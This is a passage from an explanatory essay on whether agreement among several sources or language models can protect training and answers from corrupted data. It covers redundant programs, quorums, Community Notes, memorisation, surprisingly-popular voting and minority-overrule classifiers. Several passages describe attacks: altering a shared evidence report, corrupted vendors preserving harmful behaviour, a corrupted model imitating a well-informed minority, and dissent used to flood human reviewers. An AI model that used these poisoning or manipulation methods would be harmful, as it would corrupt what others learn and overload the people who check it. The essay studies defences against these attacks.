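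Another option is to use diverse sources only to detect errors, not to correct them. Knight and Leveson described a control system on the Airbus A310 that ran two different programs and disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart, so the aircraft would have to land using backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. These systems still fail if both programs make the same mistake, but they don't have to work out which program is right when the two differ. They need a safe state to fall back on, which a train has more often than an aircraft.

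Different sources can also lose their independence when they consult the same material. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, gave 34 language models 169 radiology questions, first without help and then with the same report of relevant evidence. The report raised the average share of models that answered correctly from 74% to 81%, and the typical majority from 85% of the models to 97%. Agreement grew on 95 questions where the majority was right and on 11 where it was wrong, so the report helped far more often than it hurt. But because all 34 models had read it, their near-unanimous answers partly reflected the report rather than 34 independent judgments, and an attacker who could alter the report would not need to corrupt any of the models.

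Learning theorists have asked how much independence a developer can get from the training process itself. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied the probability that all of several models are wrong about the same input. For a yes-or-no question, this is also the probability that a unanimous vote is wrong. If a single model has probability *q* of misjudging a given input, and each of *t* models trains on its own fresh sample, the probability that they all misjudge it is

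*qᵗ*.

With *q* = 0.2 and three models, that is 0.8%. Using three models requires three times as much data, and Cohen and colleagues asked whether a developer could get the same protection by training several times on one dataset.

The value of agreement depends on where the errors come from. Many training methods make random choices, such as the order of the examples. If an unlucky choice causes an error, training again with different choices may fix it. Cohen and colleagues proved that for one class of stable learning methods, the risk of a joint error shrinks exponentially with the number of runs on the same data.

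Repeating the training, however, cannot supply information that the dataset lacks. Suppose that one loan applicant in a thousand belongs to a group with unusual but sound finances. A sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from the group, in which case every model trained on it may reject all the group's members. With 7,000 applicants, the chance falls to 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, reducing the probability of a joint error to γ requires more data by a factor that grows in proportion to log(1/γ), whatever method the developer uses.

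Fresh data helps only if it would usually lead a model to the right answer. If a model has a 90% chance of learning a common misconception from any sample, three models trained on separate samples will all be wrong 73% of the time. Dividing up the public web would therefore protect much better against a few planted pages than against a widely repeated mistake.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

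A system can give more weight to agreement between sources that are known to differ. The formula for effective sources supports this. Two sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.3 independent ones, but with a correlation of −0.5 they count as 4, because when one is too high the other is usually too low.

The social network X uses this idea in Community Notes, a system in which users write notes to correct or explain posts and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. In outline, X's method predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

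μ + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤfₙ*.

Here μ is the average rating, *iᵤ* is how generous the user tends to be, and *iₙ* is how helpful the note is to people in general. The numbers *fᵤ* and *fₙ* place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is large when the two are on the same side. A program finds the values that best fit all the ratings, so the scale comes from who tends to agree with whom, and nobody labels the users as left or right. A note needs a high enough *iₙ* to appear publicly.

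For example, suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1, 10 have a viewpoint of −1, all are equally generous, and μ is 0.5. All 90 raters on the larger side call Note A helpful, and all 10 on the other side call it unhelpful. On each side, 80% of raters call Note B helpful.

| | Larger side (90) | Smaller side (10) | Overall approval | Viewpoint, *fₙ* | General helpfulness, *iₙ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
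| Note A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |

A simple vote would favour Note A, but the formula attributes all of Note A's support to raters' viewpoints and scores Note B higher. Adding another thousand raters to the larger side would not change this, so the method resists a faction that relies on numbers alone.

The protection covers only the kind of disagreement the scale measures. People who disagree about politics may still share a false belief about medicine, and their agreement on it would look like strong support. A true note that one side dislikes may never appear, a drawback of any demanding quorum. An attacker with many accounts could also build rating histories on both sides, then have all the accounts approve the same false note.

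Applying the method to language models would require models that reliably disagree along some dimension, so that agreement between models on opposite sides would be informative. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that such models may be hard to find among the most accurate ones. A developer might have to create the difference deliberately, for instance by training models on sources with opposing biases, and accept that some of the models will be less accurate individually.

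## What is lost when only agreed material is learned?

A quorum keeps out claims that few sources support, and some of those claims are true. Suppose seven honest sources each independently report a common fact with probability 0.6 and a rare fact with probability 0.1. With a quorum of four, the common fact gets through 71% of the time and the rare one only 0.3% of the time. Most sources leave out the rare fact because they don't know it, but a quorum treats the omission the same way as disagreement.

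| Quorum | Common fact accepted, % | Rare fact accepted, % | Corrupted sources needed to plant a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | 52 | 1 |
| 2 | 98 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 90 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 71 | 0.3 | 4 |

Lowering the quorum to two gives the rare fact a much better chance, but two corrupted sources can then plant a falsehood.

Adding sources helps if the number of corrupted ones stays the same. With a quorum of four and about 47 honest sources, the rare fact would be accepted as often as the common one is with seven honest sources. But if an adversary can corrupt a fifth of all sources, the quorum must exceed a fifth of the total. A fact that appears in only a tenth of the sources will then almost never reach the quorum, however many sources there are.

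A developer could set a lower quorum for claims that no source contradicts. An adversary would then choose subjects that honest sources don't cover, like the Estonian treason case.

### Why a single example can matter

Each rare fact matters little, but there may be very many of them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, used this to explain why accurate models fit nearly all their training examples, including odd and mislabelled ones. A class such as "bird" contains subgroups that differ in species, viewpoint and setting. A few of these subgroups are common and many are rare. A model may not recognise a subgroup until it has trained on at least one example from it.

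Suppose a collection of *n* photographs has only one of a bird seen from directly below. If such pictures make up about 1/*n* of all photographs, learning its label will help with roughly one future photograph in *n*. If such a picture will never recur, learning its label won't help at all. The learner cannot tell from one example which kind it has, so to learn the useful examples it has to memorise the useless ones too.

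Feldman defined the memorisation of example *i* as

P(correct on *i* after training on everything) − P(correct on *i* after training on everything except *i*).

A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it trained on it.

Feldman estimated what a learner loses by not memorising, using an example with 50,000 kinds of item, where the frequency of the *i*-th most common kind is proportional to 1/*i*. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one of their kind. With ten classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

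By this definition, memorisation conflicts with the certificates for models trained on separate parts of the data. Suppose a certificate proves that deleting any one training example cannot change the system's answer for a photograph. If that photograph is in the training data, deleting it cannot change the answer, so its memorisation value is zero.

Feldman assumed that the label on a lone example is more likely to be right than any other label. This assumption is reasonable for a carefully labelled collection, but an adversary who can add examples can make it false for any subject they choose.

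### Removing the memorised examples

Measuring memorisation directly would require retraining a model many times without each example in turn. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it.

In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, researchers found 1,015 pairs of a memorised training image and a test image in which training on the first raised accuracy on the second by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended this strongly on only one training image. The researchers then removed the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000.

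| Test images | Accuracy with all training images, % | Accuracy after the removal, % |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1 | 73.5 |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.1 | 45.4 |

The 888 images accounted for almost the whole loss, which a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily overlook.

Some of the benefit of memorisation came from flaws in the collection. In the pairs with the strongest effects, the two images were nearly always close copies or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of those were similar-looking images from different sets. The researchers found only 35 pairs among handwritten digits, which vary much less. On the larger ImageNet collection, removing the most memorised third of the images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random third.

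*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the tests to language tasks. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), concluded that experiments on images and language support Feldman's theory, but that it is unclear how far the theory's assumptions apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

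### Which groups lose the most accuracy

Differential privacy formally limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's record, and it also limits memorisation. In its basic form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy.

Suppose a model would guess a person's label with probability 0.1 without training on that person's record. With ε = 1, training on the record can raise this to at most 0.1 × *e*, or about 0.27. Two similar records can raise it to about 0.74. With three, the factor is *e*³, or about 20, so the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the probability. The model can therefore learn a pattern that many people share, but not one that appears in a single record.

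Feldman cited results from Papernot and colleagues in which private training lowered overall accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on a harder set of house numbers.

Feldman and Zhang concluded that any technique that limits memorisation will reduce accuracy most for under-represented groups. They noted that Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov had already observed this with private training in their 2019 paper, *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. The loss can be hard to see in an average. If a group makes up 5% of users and its accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

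Training methods that resist corrupted workers can have a similar effect. When Karimireddy and colleagues tested several, some neglected the rarer handwritten digits. Centred clipping lost almost no accuracy in the same test, which suggests that the size of the loss depends on the method, though the test involved digits rather than groups of people.

### When the minority is right

Sometimes most sources share a misconception and disagree with the few that know better. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting answers by confidence did not help, because both sides were about equally confident.

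The researchers also asked each person to predict how others would vote, then chose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that got more votes than predicted. People who voted yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who voted no expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore too high, and "no" was surprisingly popular. When the researchers asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, "yes" got more votes than predicted, so the method kept the majority's answer.

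The researchers used a simple mathematical model of the two questions to show that votes and confidence alone cannot be enough.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
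| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

The first three rows are the same for both questions, so any rule that uses only votes and confidence must give both the same answer and get one wrong. The predictions differ because they depend on how people would vote if the claim were true and how they would vote if it were false. Voters know both figures but not which one applies, so their predictions fall in between. For Philadelphia, 67% would vote yes if the claim were false and 95% if it were true, so the predictions are higher than the actual vote of 67%. For Columbia, 67% would vote yes if the claim were true and 17% if it were false, so the predictions are lower than the actual vote.

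Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted close votes, so the method had little room to change the result.

The art questions show how voting can amplify a shared assumption. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. All the professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that knowledge once for each person.

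The proof that the method works assumes a large group whose members know how people would vote if each answer were true. Some members must also have evidence for the right answer, since the method cannot supply knowledge that nobody has.

The method also assumes honest predictions, and a small dishonest minority can exploit this. Suppose eight of ten people vote for the true answer and correctly predict that it will get 80% of the votes. Two corrupted voters choose a false answer but predict that everyone will choose the true one. This raises the average prediction for the true answer to 84%, which is more than the 80% it receives, so the false answer wins because it got more votes than predicted. Prelec and colleagues suggested rewarding people for accurate predictions and honest answers, but a reward may not deter an attacker who gains more from the false answer.

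### Surprisingly popular answers from language models

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to language models. It used a program, rather than the models' own predictions, to estimate how many votes to expect for each answer, based on how often the models had agreed on other questions.

In a simulation by Ai and colleagues, four models had accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on questions with two options. The surprisingly popular answer was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a majority vote. They also proved that the right answer's average advantage is smaller under the adapted method than under a majority vote if the models err independently and do no worse than guessing.

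The method can penalise good models for agreeing. Suppose two models are always right, two guess at random, and both guessers pick the same wrong answer. The vote is tied at two each. Because the good models always agree with each other, the method calculates that their answer should get 2.3 votes on average. It gets only two, so the method picks the wrong answer.

The result is weak evidence about the original method. The program took its expectations from the models' general behaviour, so those expectations could not show that a particular question was misleading, the way the people's predictions about Philadelphia did. In a test closer to the original, each model would predict the others' answers.

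Ai and colleagues proposed giving each model a weight based on its estimated accuracy *x*. With *K* answer options, the best weight for models that err independently is

log((*K* − 1)*x* / (1 − *x*)).

When a question has two options, a model that is 90% accurate gets more than five times the weight of one that is 60% accurate. The program can estimate accuracy from how the models agree, without knowing the right answers. On multiple-choice questions where at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong option, this weighting raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%, which still left three quarters of the answers wrong. An adversary who corrupted the most heavily weighted model would also gain more influence than under an equal vote.

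A model's own confidence may be no better a guide. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) tested a model that estimated the probability that its own answers were true. The quarter of answers with the highest estimates were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all answers. The model had only 1.7 billion parameters and generated its answers with unusually high randomness, so larger models may do better.

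### Learning when to overrule the majority

A developer could also train a program to recognise when the minority is right. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had three older models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer 1,754 questions separately and then debate them for two rounds. The models ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those.

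The researchers trained a classifier on records of the debates. Its 22 inputs included whether the minority had kept its position, whether it had introduced new arguments and how often the other models had endorsed its reasoning. Another model, GPT-4o, rated the arguments to produce eight of the inputs. The classifier then decided whether to replace the majority's answer with the minority's.

| Who decides | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in overall accuracy, percentage points |
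|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |
| GPT-4o acting as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Perfect judge | 175 | 0 | +9.98 |

The classifier helped because it rarely intervened. The gain may be overstated, as He and colleagues warned, because they tuned how readily the classifier intervened on each set of questions using the same predictions they then scored. With one setting for all the questions, the best gain was 1.08 points.

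The models in these debates were not trying to deceive anyone. A corrupted model could learn to behave like a well-informed minority by holding its position and adding new arguments. In six of the nine wrong reversals, the classifier had already mistaken an honest but wrong minority for a well-informed one because it behaved this way.

Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a program to pick the answer most likely to be right, even if it was in the minority. With three small models, the program beat a majority vote by 8.1 percentage points. Like the classifier, it needs training questions with known answers, so it may be less reliable on subjects where nobody has checked the answers.

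No selection method can find the right answer if none of the sources has it. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) sampled 16 answers per question from each of three models on 150 competition mathematics questions. When the majority was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 only 43% of the time.

New evidence was more useful than further discussion. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to solve the problem, and replaced the majority's answer if at least six of the programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed anything. Letting a stronger model overrule a weaker one's vote was not demonstrably better than using the stronger model alone.

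### What to do when sources disagree

The system has to respond to a disagreement even when nobody can tell which side is right. An adversary may cause disagreement to trigger that response.

| Response | What it costs | What an adversary gains by forcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | right answers that lack enough support | silence on a chosen subject |
| Fall back on a base model | whatever the sources could have taught on that point | the old behaviour, including its faults |
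| Ask a person | time and money for every case | delay, or reviewers too busy to check carefully |
| Keep the claim but label it disputed | users must judge for themselves | doubt about a true claim, or attention for a false one |

In the debates recorded by He and colleagues, abstaining on every split would have avoided 175 wrong answers but given up 511 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a right one does good. Bounds on abstention for consensus sampling do not settle whether abstaining is worthwhile, because they limit how often a system abstains but not how much is lost when it does.

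If a person had reviewed every question on which the three models disagreed, they would have had to review 39% of the questions. One corrupted model could raise that to 100% by always dissenting, whereas a majority vote would have ignored it whenever the other two agreed. Human review is most useful when the reviewer can check something independently, for example by phoning the fire service about an explosion. A reviewer who only reads the same sources adds little more than another vote.

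The risk of falling back on a base model depends on what the developer is trying to change. Suppose the base model begins a harmful reply with probability 0.30, and a developer buys data from five vendors to correct this. Four vendors' teachers lower the probability to 0.02, but the teacher from a corrupted fifth vendor leaves it at 0.30. Under the base-relative rule of Narang and colleagues, the probability stays at 0.30 before rescaling because the teachers did not all lower it, so one corrupted vendor can preserve a fault. The minimum rule would reduce the probability to 0.02, but it can also let one corrupted vendor suppress a useful skill.

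Labelling suits rare facts that only one source reports and no source contradicts. A search system could write "according to one local newspaper" and let the user decide how much to trust it. Labelling is harder in training, because a model might learn the claim without the label. Labels can also create false doubt. If one dissenting page in ten is enough to mark a claim as disputed, an attacker needs only one page to discredit a fact that nine others support.

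A developer could limit such attacks by recording which sources cause the most disagreement and giving them less power to trigger a response. But a source with rare knowledge will also often disagree with the others, so the developer would have to check some of its claims against outside evidence before reducing its influence.
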